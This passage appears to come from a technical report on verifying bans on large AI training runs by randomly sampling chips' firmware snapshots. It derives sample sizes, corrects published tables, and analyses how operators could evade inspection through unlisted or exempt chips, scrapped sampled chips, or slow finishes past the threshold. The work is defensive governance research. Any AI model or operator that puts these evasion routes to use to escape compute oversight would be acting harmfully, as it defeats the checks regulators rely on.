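The binomial form overstates the sample size in small facilities. If a run occupies 10 of 1,000 chips, it gives 299 reads when 258 are enough. It assumes a constant 1% chance that each read finds one of the run's chips, but that chance rises as inspectors rule out other chips. After they rule out 250, the run's 10 chips make up 1.3% of the remaining 750. A rough correction is to reduce the binomial sample by half the fraction of the facility that inspectors read. Here they read about a quarter, so the correction is about 13%, close to the exact 14%.

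How far the binomial form overstates the sample size depends on the fraction of chips inspectors must read, not on the size of the building. To catch a run on only 20 of 200,000 chips, inspectors would have to read 14% of them, and the exact form saves more than 2,000 reads compared with the binomial. For a run on 2 of 20,000 chips, the binomial form gives 29,956 reads, which is more than the number of chips, while the exact form gives 15,528.

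The IAEA's simple formula stays within two reads of the exact number in every row. Krieger and Burr checked it for the agency in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* and found that, in all cases relevant to safeguards, the exact calculation gives the same number or up to three fewer. The refinement shows why the gap is so small, since it lowers the result by (1 − β^(1/K)) × (K − 1)/2, which is always less than half of ln(1/β). That limit is 1.5 reads at 95% detection and 2.3 at 99%, however large the facility.

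Krieger and Burr still prefer the exact method when samples are expensive. So do Lee, Kim and colleagues, who conclude in *Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection*, a poster from South Korea's safeguards institute, that the IAEA's method overestimates sample sizes. They also show that the IAEA's procedure has two corrected forms, one based on the binomial formula and one on the formula with β^(1/K), and switches between them depending on whether the sample or the number of defective items is smaller. The table follows the same pattern. The uncorrected binomial form is closer to the exact result for the two large runs, where the sample is smaller than K, and the IAEA's simple formula is closer in the other three rows. For chip inspections, saving one or two reads out of 466 hardly matters. Inspectors should use the exact form because it is easy to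 compute and leaves no room for dispute.

Wendelberger (2022), a later paper with the same title as the 2015 Los Alamos paper, warns that approximations in use can make samples too small as well as too large. This seems to contradict the proof that they are always safe, but the 2015 paper explains how it can happen. In an inventory of 78 items, a defect rate of 3% means 2.34 defective items. Software will accept 2.34 in the exact formula and return a sample of 56. Wendelberger argues that this is wrong because an inventory cannot contain 2.34 defective items. The 2015 paper instead assumes 2 defective items with probability 66% and 3 with probability 34%, which still averages 2.34, and finds that this takes 58 checks.

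The objection matters less for a training run. K is the threshold divided by the most computation one chip can do, so a run that needs 2.34 chips must use at least 3. Finding one of 3 chips among 78 takes only 49 reads. Using the fractional K in the formula therefore gives a slightly oversized sample, which rounding K up to the next whole chip corrects. When K is in the thousands, rounding makes a negligible difference.

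Simulation can check these calculations independently. A computer marks K of N chips, draws n at random, records whether any of those drawn are marked, and repeats this many times. Joyce and colleagues did this for fuel pools and found that 10,000 repetitions were enough to reproduce the calculated detection probabilities. If the true miss probability is 5%, an estimate from 10,000 repetitions is typically within about 0.2 percentage points of it. Their simulation also revealed a mistake in an earlier analysis, which had suggested that the order in which inspectors use different instruments affects the chance of detection. The simulation gave 91% for both orders, and Joyce and colleagues traced the discrepancy to ten items missing from a term in the earlier formula.

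### Choosing the confidence level

Inspectors or the governments behind them have to choose the detection probability, also called the confidence level, which the calculations so far took as given. The formulas only give how many reads each choice requires. That number is roughly proportional to ln(1/β), where β is the probability of missing the run, so 99% confidence takes about 1.54 times as many reads as 95%. Each tenfold cut in β adds about 2.3N/K reads. The table gives exact sample sizes for the facility with 200,000 chips.

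| Detection probability | Reads for 10^26 FLOP | Reads for 10^25 FLOP | Compared with 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 | 108 | 0.23 |
| 90% | 35 | 357 | 0.77 |
| 95% | 46 | 464 | 1 |
| 99% | 70 | 713 | 1.54 |
| 99.9% | 104 | 1,068 | 2.31 |

For the smaller run, raising the chance of detection from 95% to 99% requires reading 249 more chips, which would take about a quarter of an inspector's year at Shavit's pace. Whether that is worth it depends on how bad a missed run would be and how much a 5% chance of escaping detection would tempt an operator.

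Other inspection systems don't agree on a detection probability. The IAEA's 1982 manual says only that it should be high and leaves β to the planners, with 5% in its worked examples. But safeguards specialists also work with much lower detection probabilities. One plan that Joyce and colleagues analyze uses 318 measurements to reach a target of 50% in a pool of 2,000 fuel assemblies. Another, with 100 measurements in a pool of 2,500 assemblies, achieves only 13%.

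Part of the reason is that K can be very small in nuclear inspections. If a thief emptied 4 of the 2,500 assemblies, finding one of them with 95% probability would take about 1,320 checks, more than half of the pool, even with perfect instruments. A 50% probability would still take about 400. A large training run involves hundreds or thousands of chips, so inspectors can reach 95% or 99% by checking a much smaller share of the facility. The low detection probabilities in some nuclear plans are therefore a poor precedent for data center inspections.

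Plant inspectors commonly use a 95% confidence level, according to FAO. Its standard cautions that very high levels quickly become difficult to achieve and that low ones mean little. Countries may also require more confidence for plants that people will grow than for plants they will eat, and may take past violations into account. Data center inspectors could similarly use 95% as the normal level and 99% for an operator who has broken the rules before.

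The US Department of Energy instead keeps the confidence level at 95% for all nuclear material and varies the share of defective items that inspectors must be able to find, as Wendelberger explains. The share is 3% for the most sensitive category, 5% for the next and 10% for the rest. In a large inventory, inspectors must check 99, 59 and 29 items respectively.

A cautious estimate of the run's share of the chips matters more than a very high confidence level. Halving the miss probability from 5% to 2.5% adds about 23% to the number of reads, while halving the number of chips in the run doubles it. Suppose inspectors plan for a run of 10^26 FLOP with 16-bit numbers and read 46 chips, but the operator trained with 8-bit numbers at full speed and needed only 6,430 chips. Their detection probability is then 78% instead of 95%. If they had chosen a confidence level of 99% and read 70 chips, it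 would be 90%. They would need 92 reads to reach 95%.

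## Correcting for chips whose records do not show the run

The sample sizes of 46 reads for a run of 10^26 FLOP and 464 for one of 10^25 FLOP are based on the assumption that every read of a chip from the run produces a hit. In practice, some of those chips will have lost their record or never saved one. The read sensitivity, q, is the chance that reading a chip from the run produces a hit.

To get a hit, inspectors must draw one of the run's chips, which happens with probability K/N, and then find evidence on it, which happens with probability q. The product qK/N therefore replaces the share K/N in the binomial form:

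n = ln β / ln(1 − qK/N)

For small shares and 95% detection, the number of reads needed is close to 3N/(qK), so it grows in proportion to 1/q. At a sensitivity of 90%, catching the larger run takes 51 reads and catching the smaller one takes 517. At 50%, they take 92 and 931, the same as if each run had used half as many chips and all of their records showed it.

If several things can go wrong independently, q is the product of the chances that each goes right. Suppose a chip from the run has a 95% chance of having saved a snapshot, a 99% chance of still having it, and a 98% chance of being readable. Then q is 92%, and catching the smaller run takes 504 reads.

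This correction only works for problems that affect some chips but not others. If the firmware has a backdoor that disables logging, or if the operator can produce a fake training transcript that passes inspection, every chip in the run is affected and reading more chips doesn't help. A 10% chance of such a flaw limits the detection probability to 90%, even if inspectors read every chip in the facility. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the method for checking transcripts is one to five years from being ready. Inspectors should leave such flaws out of q and report them separately.

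### Lost records and missing chips

A snapshot can disappear after the firmware has saved it. If the chip stores the hashes itself and has room for only the latest ten, the operator can put it to permitted work after the run until new hashes push out the old ones. With one snapshot every ten days on average, a chip that inspectors read 90 days after the run has a 41% chance of having lost all its evidence. With room for 20 hashes, the chance is 0.1%. A hash typically takes up 32 bytes, so there is little reason not to store more. Sending the hashes to a trusted server, the other option in Shavit's design, avoids the problem and also preserves the records of chips that later break.

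Chips break often in large runs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes a training job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, 78% of them caused by hardware. At that rate, a 90-day run on 12,860 chips would have about 330 interruptions if each server held eight chips. These interruptions barely affect the number of chips that inspectors can find. Most large training systems need all their chips to work at the same time, so engineers replace a failed chip with a standby, which then holds a shard of the same run, and the run ends on as many chips as it started with.

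Chip failures between the end of the run and the inspection probably remove only a little evidence. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 55 days of training on a cluster of 504 NVIDIA B200 chips. It mentions one chip that the operators replaced because its server no longer recognized it, and inspectors might not be able to read such a chip's log. One case is weak evidence, but at the same rate a run on 12,860 chips would lose about 42 of them, or 0.3%, in 90 days. That loss would increase the number of chips inspectors must read by less than one.

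Chips missing from the inspectors' list are a much bigger problem. They lower K, the number of the run's chips that inspectors can draw. If the operator uses 5,000 unlisted H100s for the run of 10^26 FLOP, only 7,860 of the run's chips are on the list, and inspectors need 75 reads instead of 46. The run of 10^25 FLOP would fit entirely on 1,286 unlisted chips, and in that case no number of reads would find it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that its own proposals have the same limit, since checks on monitored chips cannot rule out training in secret data centers.

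Existing records are a poor basis for the list. Avellar and Grunewald point out that US export filings show how many chips a buyer has received in total, not how many are in the building today. Baker and colleagues propose checking the owners and locations of random samples of chips from manufacture until destruction. They think inspectors could perhaps do this retroactively for many chips already in use.

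Inspectors can also look for unlisted chips in the buildings they visit. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, suggests counting the chips in server rooms and checking some of their identifiers against the list. Inspectors would also check rooms that supposedly contain no chips, and watch the exits in case staff move chips out of rooms not yet inspected.

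Exemptions have the same effect as gaps in the list. Because firmware can't reliably distinguish training from other heavy computing, Shavit accepts that some chips must run without snapshot logging, at least at first. The guarantee then covers only the chips the operator agrees to have monitored. If 10% of the example facility were exempt, the operator would have 20,000 unmonitored chips, more than enough for either run. An exemption is safe only if it covers far fewer chips than K or if the exempt chips cannot work together on a large run. Shavit suggests restricting the connections between exempt chips, but leaves open how inspectors would confirm afterwards that the restriction was in place.

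### When the operator cannot produce a chip

Suppose inspectors announce the 464 serial numbers they have drawn, and the operator replies that a few of those chips have burned out and been scrapped. If the inspectors simply draw replacements, the operator can hide the run with little effort. A sample with a 95% chance of detection contains only about three of the run's chips on average, and this is also true of the 46 reads for the larger run. The operator knows which chips those are and needs to make only those unavailable.

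If inspectors excused up to four missing chips, less than 1% of the sample, the chance of catching the run of 10^25 FLOP would fall from 95% to about 18%. The operator could plausibly claim that the missing chips were out of service. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) used two and a half years of error data from an American research system to project that larger systems would need 5% to 20% spare GPUs, so a few percent of a facility's chips could easily be out of service on the day of an inspection.

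A chip that the operator cannot produce should therefore count as a finding that the operator must explain before inspectors can close the case. It then counts the same as a hit in the detection probability, so the operator gains nothing by making chips disappear. A missing chip does not prove that a forbidden run took place, since honest operators lose chips too.

Operators should have to report every broken, sold or scrapped chip before inspectors reveal the sample, so that real losses can be treated fairly. Operators won't yet know which chips are in the sample, so to hide the smaller run they would have to write off all 1,286 of its chips. At the rate in Lablup's cluster, a facility with 200,000 chips would replace about 650 in 90 days. Writing off another 1,286 would roughly triple that number and attract attention. Shavit would have inspectors investigate if a large number of an operator's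 chips were lost or destroyed beyond recognition. That is the right response to losses reported before inspectors reveal the sample, but afterward even one missing chip is enough to justify questions.

Broken chips should stay available to inspectors for a while. Baker's 2023 paper considers requiring facilities to store chips for a set period before destroying them, or having inspectors and cameras present when they do. It also suggests a minimum time between receiving a chip and shipping it out, so that a facility can't always claim that the chips inspectors ask for have just left. If a stored chip no longer works, inspectors can use the hashes it sent to the server instead.

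### The snapshot term

Shavit's sample-size equation accounts for the chance that a chip was used in the run but never saved a snapshot of it, which is one cause of low sensitivity.

Suppose the firmware saves snapshots at random moments, f times per day on average, and the chip works on the run for T days. Divide those days into m short slices. The chance of a snapshot in any one slice is about fT/m, so the chance that all m slices pass without one is (1 − fT/m)^m. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−fT). (Statisticians call this a Poisson process.) The chance that the chip has at least one snapshot is therefore

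q = 1 − e^(−fT).

At 0.1 snapshots per day, a chip that works on the run for 30 days saves three on average. The chance that it saves none is e^(−3), or 5%, so q, the chance that it saves at least one, is 95%. After 90 days, q is 99.99%. These figures count every snapshot from the run, including those taken before the run crossed the threshold, which prove nothing by themselves.

Putting this q into the formula for n almost gives Shavit's equation (1). Shavit writes C for the number of chips on the list (N here), s for the number of reads (n), and p for the detection probability (1 − β), and spells out K as H/(aT). In the notation used here, the equation is

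n ≥ ln β / ln(1 − (K/N) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm))) × Tm/T,

where Tm is the monitoring period, the number of days between one round of sampling and the next. The factor Tm/T divides the reads among the rounds that take place during a long run. If the run lasts exactly one monitoring period, the factor is 1 and n is the total.

The exponent uses Tm instead of T because the run may still be in progress when inspectors first sample the facility. A chip that has worked on the run for one monitoring period has had only Tm days to save a snapshot. It has had more time by later rounds, so using Tm for every round understates q and makes the sample slightly larger than necessary.

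Shavit derives equation (1) in an appendix that contains a misprint. The appendix gives the chance of detecting the run in r rounds of sampling as (1 − pₙ)^r, where pₙ is the chance that one round misses it. That is the chance that every round detects the run, which falls as inspectors add rounds. The correct expression is 1 − pₙ^r. With three rounds that each miss half the time, the misprinted expression gives 12.5% and the correct one gives 87.5%. The next line of the derivation places the exponent correctly, so equation (1) is unaffected.

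For long runs, the snapshot term makes so little difference that Baker's 2023 paper drops it. At 0.1 snapshots per day, a chip that trained for a year would have no snapshot with probability e^(−36.5), which is practically zero. Baker considers a world with 2.5 billion AI chips in which a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year, and finds that inspectors would need to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips annually for a 90% chance of detecting it.

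### Recalculating Shavit's table

Shavit applied the equation to several models, some of them hypothetical, and tabulated the reads per year needed for 90% detection. Shavit assumed H100s at full speed, 0.1 snapshots per day, and 30-day runs and monitoring periods.

PaLM, a language model that Google presented in 2022, took 2.56 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Training it in 30 days would have required 988 H100s. If the operator owns 100,000 H100s, the run's share is 0.988%, and multiplying that by a q of 95.02% gives 0.938%. The equation then gives 244.2 reads, which rounds up to 245. With 365/30 rounds in a year, this comes to about 2,980 reads per year, the number in Shavit's table.

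The next table repeats the calculation for other models. Its last column leaves the number of reads per round unrounded.

| Model | Chips for a 30-day run | Reads per year in Shavit's table | Reads per year from equation (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 121 | 24,300 | 24,320 |
| Chinchilla | 222 | 13,300 | 13,250 |
| PaLM | 988 | 2,980 | 2,971 |
| Hypothetical, 280 billion weights | 3,819 | 771 | 758 |
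| Hypothetical, 1 trillion weights | 48,997 | 60 | 45 |

The two columns differ more as the run gets larger because the published numbers match the linear shortcut, ln(1/β) divided by qK/N, rather than the equation printed above them. The difference is negligible when the run uses a small share of the chips, but the trillion-weight model would occupy 49% of the 100,000 chips. At that share, the shortcut gives 4.9 reads per round and the equation gives 3.7, which rounds up to four reads per round, or about 49 per year.

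The shortcut fails more visibly for an operator with only 1,000 chips. The published table lists 29 reads per year for PaLM, but the run would occupy 988 of the 1,000 chips, so a single read per round would have a 94% chance of catching it. The table also lists 7 reads per year for the model with 280 billion weights. Training that model in the 30 days that the table assumes would require 3,819 chips, and on 1,000 chips it would take 115 days. The equation has no solution here because it would require the logarithm of a negative number.

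None of these errors is dangerous, since the shortcut always overestimates the number of reads needed. But the scale of the examples is now dated. A stockpile of 100,000 chips was large when Shavit wrote in 2023, whereas by early 2026 Salpekar and colleagues at Meta had tested a training system on 98,000 GPUs working together.

### How often to save snapshots

More frequent snapshots raise q and reduce the number of reads, but they slow training. When the firmware freezes one chip to copy its weights, the other chips in the run may have to wait for it. At 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, a run on 12,860 chips would stop about 1,286 times a day.

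The training time lost depends on how much data the firmware copies at each stop. Salpekar and colleagues found that a GPU needs about 60 milliseconds to fetch a gigabyte from the memory of its server's main processor. If copying in the other direction is equally fast, a 10-gigabyte weight shard takes 0.6 seconds. The stops add up to 13 minutes a day, or 0.9% of the training time, if none of them overlap. If the firmware can't locate the weights and copies the entire memory of a chip such as the B200, which holds 192 gigabytes, each stop takes 11.5 seconds and the run loses about four hours a day, or 17%. Shavit expects operators to accept an overhead of 1% much more easily than one of 20%, so firmware that can locate the weights would be much more acceptable to them.

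Fewer snapshots would also help. The next table shows how many reads inspectors need for a 95% chance of detecting a 90-day run in the facility with 200,000 chips if they sample once, after the run has ended.

| Average time between snapshots | Read sensitivity | Reads for 10^26 FLOP | Reads for 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 99.99% | 46 | 465 |
| 30 days | 95% | 48 | 489 |
| 90 days | 63% | 73 | 736 |
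| 1 year | 22% | 212 | 2,131 |

Taking a snapshot every 30 days instead of every 10 cuts interruptions by two thirds and requires 24 more reads for the smaller run. Taking one every 90 days adds another 247 reads. About three snapshots per chip over the period inspectors want to cover is therefore a reasonable target. If they sample every 30 days and want each round to be informative by itself, they need a snapshot every 10 days, which is the rate in Shavit's table.

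An operator who uses many chips for a short time each, hoping that most of them never save a snapshot, makes the run easier to catch. At 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, a run on 1,286 chips for 90 days produces about 11,570 snapshots, and so does a run on 12,860 chips for nine days. Only 59% of the chips in the short run have a snapshot, but that is about 7,630 chips, nearly six times as many as in the long run. The total chip time determines the expected number of snapshots, and spreading that time over more chips leaves snapshots on more of them. Shavit proves that this holds for any snapshot rate.

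Saving snapshots on all chips at the same moment would delay the run much less, because it would stop once instead of thousands of times. Developers already do something similar to protect against crashes. In Lablup's cluster, the software paused training every 1.4 to 3.3 hours to save the state of the whole run. Each pause lasted an estimated 18 to 32 seconds, and together the pauses took up 0.2% to 0.6% of the training time.

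Shavit mentions a trusted server that would tell chips when to save, but points out that the operator could swap out the weights before passing the signal on. Simultaneous snapshots would also mean that either all the chips have a snapshot from a given period or none do. If the server sent signals at random, once every ten days on average, there would be a 5% chance of no signal in a given 30 days, and reading more chips would not help. Sending one signal a day on average would cut that chance to about one in ten trillion, and pauses of 32 seconds would take up less than 0.04% of the training time.

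## Runs just over the threshold in a very large facility

With a snapshot every ten days, nearly every chip that works on a 90-day run saves some trace of it. Inspectors can still have trouble catching a run that goes slightly over the threshold in a very large facility. The run uses such a small share of the chips that inspectors may have to read hundreds or thousands to find one that worked on it, and most of the snapshots they find from the run will date from before it crossed the threshold.

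### The sample grows with the facility's capacity

For 95% detection, inspectors need about 3N/K reads, and K is H/(a × T) if the run's chips work at full speed. Putting the second formula into the first gives

n ≈ 3 × (N × a × T)/H.

N × a × T is all the arithmetic the facility could do in T days. Dividing it by H gives the number of threshold-size runs the facility could complete in that time, and the sample is three times that number. In 90 days, the 200,000 chips in the example could complete 15.6 runs of 10^26 FLOP or 156 runs of 10^25. Tripling these gives 47 and 467 reads, close to the exact values of 46 and 464.

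Faster chips raise the number of reads as much as additional chips do, so 435,000 of Google's TPUv7s require about as many reads as a million H100s.

The next table gives exact sample sizes for 95% detection of a 90-day run on H100s at full speed.

| Chips in facility | Run on half the chips | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 5 | 3 | 46 | 458 |
| 200,000 | 5 | 46 | 464 | 4,590 |
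| 1,000,000 | 5 | 232 | 2,326 | 22,954 |

Inspectors need only five reads to catch a run on half the chips in a facility of any size, because five randomly chosen chips would all miss it with probability 1/32, or 3%. In the facility with a million chips, such a run would come to almost 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Five reads there would have only a 6% chance of catching a run of 10^26 FLOP. Enforcing a fixed threshold in a huge facility therefore takes far more reads than catching a run that uses much of the facility.

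The last column corresponds to a treaty drafted by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the compute they estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. At Shavit's pace of 1,000 chips per inspector per year, sampling a million-chip facility every 90 days for runs of that size would take 93 inspectors. The draft treaty instead gives inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, at least initially.

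Koopmanschap and Barten argue that oversight of known facilities can still work if the threshold falls, because inspectors would monitor each chip individually. They expect costs to rise mainly because more actors would be able to break the rule. Their argument doesn't apply to random sampling, which saves work only when a forbidden run needs many chips.

### A fixed threshold in growing facilities

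The largest facilities are already bigger than the one in the example. Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing capacity in one data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a growth factor of 3.3 per year. SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 held the record in February 2025 with the equivalent of 200,000 H100s. By late 2026, the company's Colossus 2, in Memphis, had reached the equivalent of 1.475 million, according to Epoch AI's data center database.

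The next table shows how many reads a 90-day run would take in successive record holders, counting each H100 equivalent as one chip.

| Date | Largest known facility | H100 equivalents | Reads for 10^26 FLOP | Reads for 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 46 | 464 |
| October 2025 | Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | 85 | 860 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 | 176 | 1,767 |
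| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 343 | 3,431 |
| January 2028 (projected) | Meta Hyperion | 3,700,000 | 861 | 8,608 |

Sampling Colossus 2 every 90 days would take one or two full-time inspectors for a threshold of 10^26 and about 14 for 10^25. That is affordable for a building that costs tens of billions of dollars, but the workload keeps growing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists a November 1 expansion of OpenAI's Stargate Abilene that added 255,000 H100 equivalents, more than the whole example facility. That expansion would add about 59 reads for the 10^26 threshold and 594 for 10^25.

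At a growth rate of 3.3 times per year, the number of reads needed to enforce a fixed threshold rises tenfold in about 23 months. Enforcing a threshold of 10^26 would then take as many reads as enforcing 10^25 does today. The trend is based on ten data points. When Epoch AI varied them at random within their likely errors, it got growth rates from 2.3 to 5.1 times per year, at which the tenfold increase would take between 17 and 33 months.

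Growth will probably be uneven, too. Epoch AI expects no facility to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It had projected a return to the trend after that, partly because of a site in Cedar Rapids, but in October it cut its projection for that site from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100 equivalents.

Frontier training runs are growing even faster than the largest facilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models is growing about five times per year and says that the largest runs have probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP. If both trends continue, a frontier run will occupy a larger share of the largest facility each year, and the number of reads needed to find it will fall by about a third annually. This supports Shavit's expectation that frontier runs will remain easy to catch, but it doesn't make runs just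 over a fixed threshold any easier to find.

Epoch AI also notes that the largest data center is not necessarily the largest training cluster, since operators may divide one site among several jobs. Dividing the site doesn't reduce the number of accelerators inspectors must read unless they have other evidence of which part to look at.

### Innocent and incriminating snapshots

In the tables so far, a read succeeds if it finds any snapshot from the run. But under a rule that forbids only training beyond H, a snapshot is incriminating only if the firmware saved it after the run passed H. The operator could have stopped at any earlier snapshot without breaking the rule.

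Suppose the threshold H is 10^26 FLOP and a run stops at 1.01H. At a steady pace over 90 days, the run passes the threshold 0.9 days before it ends. At 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, each chip has an 8.5% chance (1 − e^(−0.089)) of saving a snapshot in that time. About 1,110 of the run's roughly 12,990 chips therefore end up with evidence of a violation. Inspectors must read 540 chips, instead of 46, to have a 95% chance of finding one of these.

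An operator could make the run harder to catch by doing the permitted part quickly on many chips and the forbidden part slowly on a few. For a run of 1.1H, about 115,700 chips could do the first 10^26 FLOP in 10 days, and about 1,450 chips could do the remaining 10^25 over the next 80 days. Only those 1,450 chips would have incriminating snapshots, so inspectors would need about 413 reads, compared with 75 at a steady pace.

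This trick has a limit, because the compute beyond H also needs a minimum number of chips. The formula for K gives that number if the excess replaces the threshold. The next table compares the two patterns for H = 10^26. Its last column assumes the worst case for the inspectors, in which the forbidden part takes the full 90 days.

| Total compute | Days left after passing H, steady pace | Run's chips with an incriminating snapshot | Reads, steady pace | Reads, slow finish |
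|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01H | 0.9 | 8.5% | 540 | 4,590 |
| 1.05H | 4.3 | 35% | 126 | 929 |
| 1.1H | 8.2 | 56% | 75 | 464 |
| 1.5H | 30 | 95% | 32 | 92 |
| 2H | 45 | 99% | 23 | 46 |

For a run of size 2H, catching the slow finish takes 46 reads, the same as the original sample. The part of the run after H is as large as a threshold-size run, so a sample planned for H will find it however the operator arranges the work. This is why Shavit guarantees detection only from 2H. If the run goes at a steady pace, inspectors who read 46 chips have a 95% chance of catching runs of about 1.22H or larger, but they can't count on that pace.

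### Records with a running total

Innocent snapshots are a problem because each one shows a single moment of the run. Any snapshot would be enough if inspectors could look up the run's final size. To allow this, the firmware could label every snapshot with an identifier for the run, and a trusted server could add up the compute that all chips reported under that identifier. Inspectors could then use a snapshot from day 20 to find the final total, and a run of 1.01H would take 45 reads to catch, whether or not the operator slowed down at the end.

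A counter on the chip would not be enough. In 90 days one H100 does at most 7.8 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the threshold, so its count alone can't be used to tell how large the run is. The server needs reports from all the chips. Inspectors would still have to check training transcripts, because the operator could try to register one run under several identifiers.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a related approach called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, and inspectors verify it, for instance by rerunning some of the declared work. The operator then shows that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. This approach doesn't depend on when snapshots were saved.

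Large facilities also make compute accounting difficult. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 6.4% of the chip time available in the example facility over 90 days, so the operator must account for at least 93.6% of that time. For a run of 10^25, it must account for 99.4%. With a million chips, the figures are 98.7% and 99.87%. Much of the accounting would consist of proving that chips were idle. Epoch AI reports that idle time and maintenance typically keep data centers' average power draw to only 60–80% of capacity.

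### Does the allowance up to 2H matter?

Shavit would tolerate runs between H and 2H because a model's loss (a measure of its prediction errors) falls at best logarithmically with compute, so one extra doubling gains the operator little. Algorithmic progress also reduces the compute needed for a given performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that this compute falls by a factor of 2 to 6 per year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a range of 3 to 60. Doubling compute is therefore worth a year of algorithmic progress at a factor of 2, less than five months at a factor of 6, and two months at a factor of 60. Within a year, a developer who obeys the limit could use H to match a model that the operator trained with 2H.

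The same figures are a much bigger problem for the threshold itself. If algorithmic progress continues at a factor of 3 per year, a permitted run could after two years produce a model that originally took 9H. The allowance doubles this to 18H, but only once, while algorithmic progress compounds. Regulators would have to keep lowering H to compensate. If they cut it to a third every year while the largest facility grew 3.3-fold, the number of reads there would rise about tenfold annually. After two years, the 343 reads for Colossus 2 would become about 34,000 for its successor.

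Lowering H also has a limit. Shavit points out that consumer hardware and older chips without the necessary security features set a minimum size for the runs inspectors can reliably detect. *The Closing Window* warns that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if developers could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer GPU.

Nobody knows how fast regulators would have to lower the threshold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models trained with similar amounts of compute and found that capability rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units per year on its scale, with a median of about 0.4. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two innovations account for most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, and that both help large runs more than small ones. If so, progress may be slower for developers whom the law keeps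 below a threshold, and H could stay in place longer. But an operator who exceeds the threshold would also get more out of the same algorithms, so doubling its compute might somewhat more than double its effective compute.

Another weakness of the logarithmic argument is that it considers loss rather than capability. Shavit acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that scaling laws can't yet reliably predict what a model can do, and that some abilities seem to appear only at the largest scales. A doubling that barely changes the loss could still produce a new ability.

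#### Training that starts from an existing model

The allowance is harder to defend for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, where an operator starts from a finished model. Suppose a developer lawfully trains a model up to H and a year later uses another 0.5H for reinforcement learning. If the rule adds up both stages, the model is at 1.5H, but only the second stage falls within the current monitoring period. That stage needs as few as 6,430 chips, and inspectors need 92 reads to catch it. This case is the same as the slow finish, except that the operator doesn't have to rush the first part.

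Inspectors can add up a model's training stages only if they can trace the starting model. Someone who fine-tunes a model downloaded from the internet can't meet Shavit's requirement that every run begin from random weights, and probably has no transcript of the original training.

A small amount of extra training may also matter more than the logarithmic curve suggests. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that developers can now produce openly available models with strong reasoning using a fraction of the compute that earlier models needed. The paper concludes that regulators who rely on training compute will have to adjust their thresholds continually and eventually add tests of what models can do.

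The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a separate, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which includes any further training of models that already exist when the treaty takes effect. This closes the gap in the rules, but random sampling can't enforce the limit. A 90-day run of 10^23 FLOP fits on 13 H100s, and inspectors would have to read about 41,000 of the 200,000 chips for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The treaty also leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and at full speed such a cluster could reach 10^23 FLOP in 72 days.

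### Weighing the remedies

Raising the threshold reduces the work most. At 10^27 FLOP, inspectors would need 22 reads in a facility with a million chips and 33 in Colossus 2. But the rule would permit runs ten times as large as before. That may be acceptable to a government that only wants to know about the very largest runs, but it makes little sense for one that worries about a particular capability, since the threshold would need to be lowered as algorithmic progress reduces the compute required to reach that capability.

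Inspectors could also catch a run before it is complete by setting their detection target at a fraction of H and sampling on a rolling basis, as Shavit suggests. If the law instead halved the limit to 5 × 10^25 to catch every run of 10^26, inspectors would need 92 reads to allow for a slow finish, and honest developers would lose the right to do runs between the two figures.

A duty to declare smaller runs would burden developers less. Suppose the ban stays at 10^26 but developers must declare every run above 10^25. Every snapshot of an undeclared run is then incriminating once the run has passed 10^25. Inspectors need only 50 reads to catch an undeclared run of 1.01 × 10^26, even with a slow finish. Scher and colleagues propose a wider gap, with a ban at 10^24 and a duty to report runs above 10^22 before they start.

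An operator could still declare a run of 0.99H and let it continue past the threshold. But inspectors would know about that run and could follow it directly, and the draft treaty would let them demand copies of the model during training. Of the available remedies, a declaration duty removes most of the problem with innocent snapshots with the fewest extra reads. The lower line can't go down indefinitely, however, because lowering thresholds far enough to catch small dangerous models would disrupt many harmless academic and business projects, according to a warning that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites.

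More frequent snapshots help only against an operator who keeps a steady pace. With one snapshot per chip per day, inspectors would need 77 reads instead of 540 to catch such a run at 1.01H. Against a slow finish, the extra snapshots achieve almost nothing, because nearly every chip involved already has one. If each snapshot copies 10 gigabytes and stops the whole run, daily snapshots would also increase the time lost on 12,860 chips from 13 minutes a day to over two hours, or about 9% of the day.

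The last option is to keep the sample at 46 and accept a lower chance of detection near the threshold. If the run keeps a steady pace, 46 reads have a 22% chance of catching it at 1.01H and an 84% chance at 1.1H. If it has a slow finish, the chances are 3% at 1.01H, 26% at 1.1H and 78% at 1.5H.

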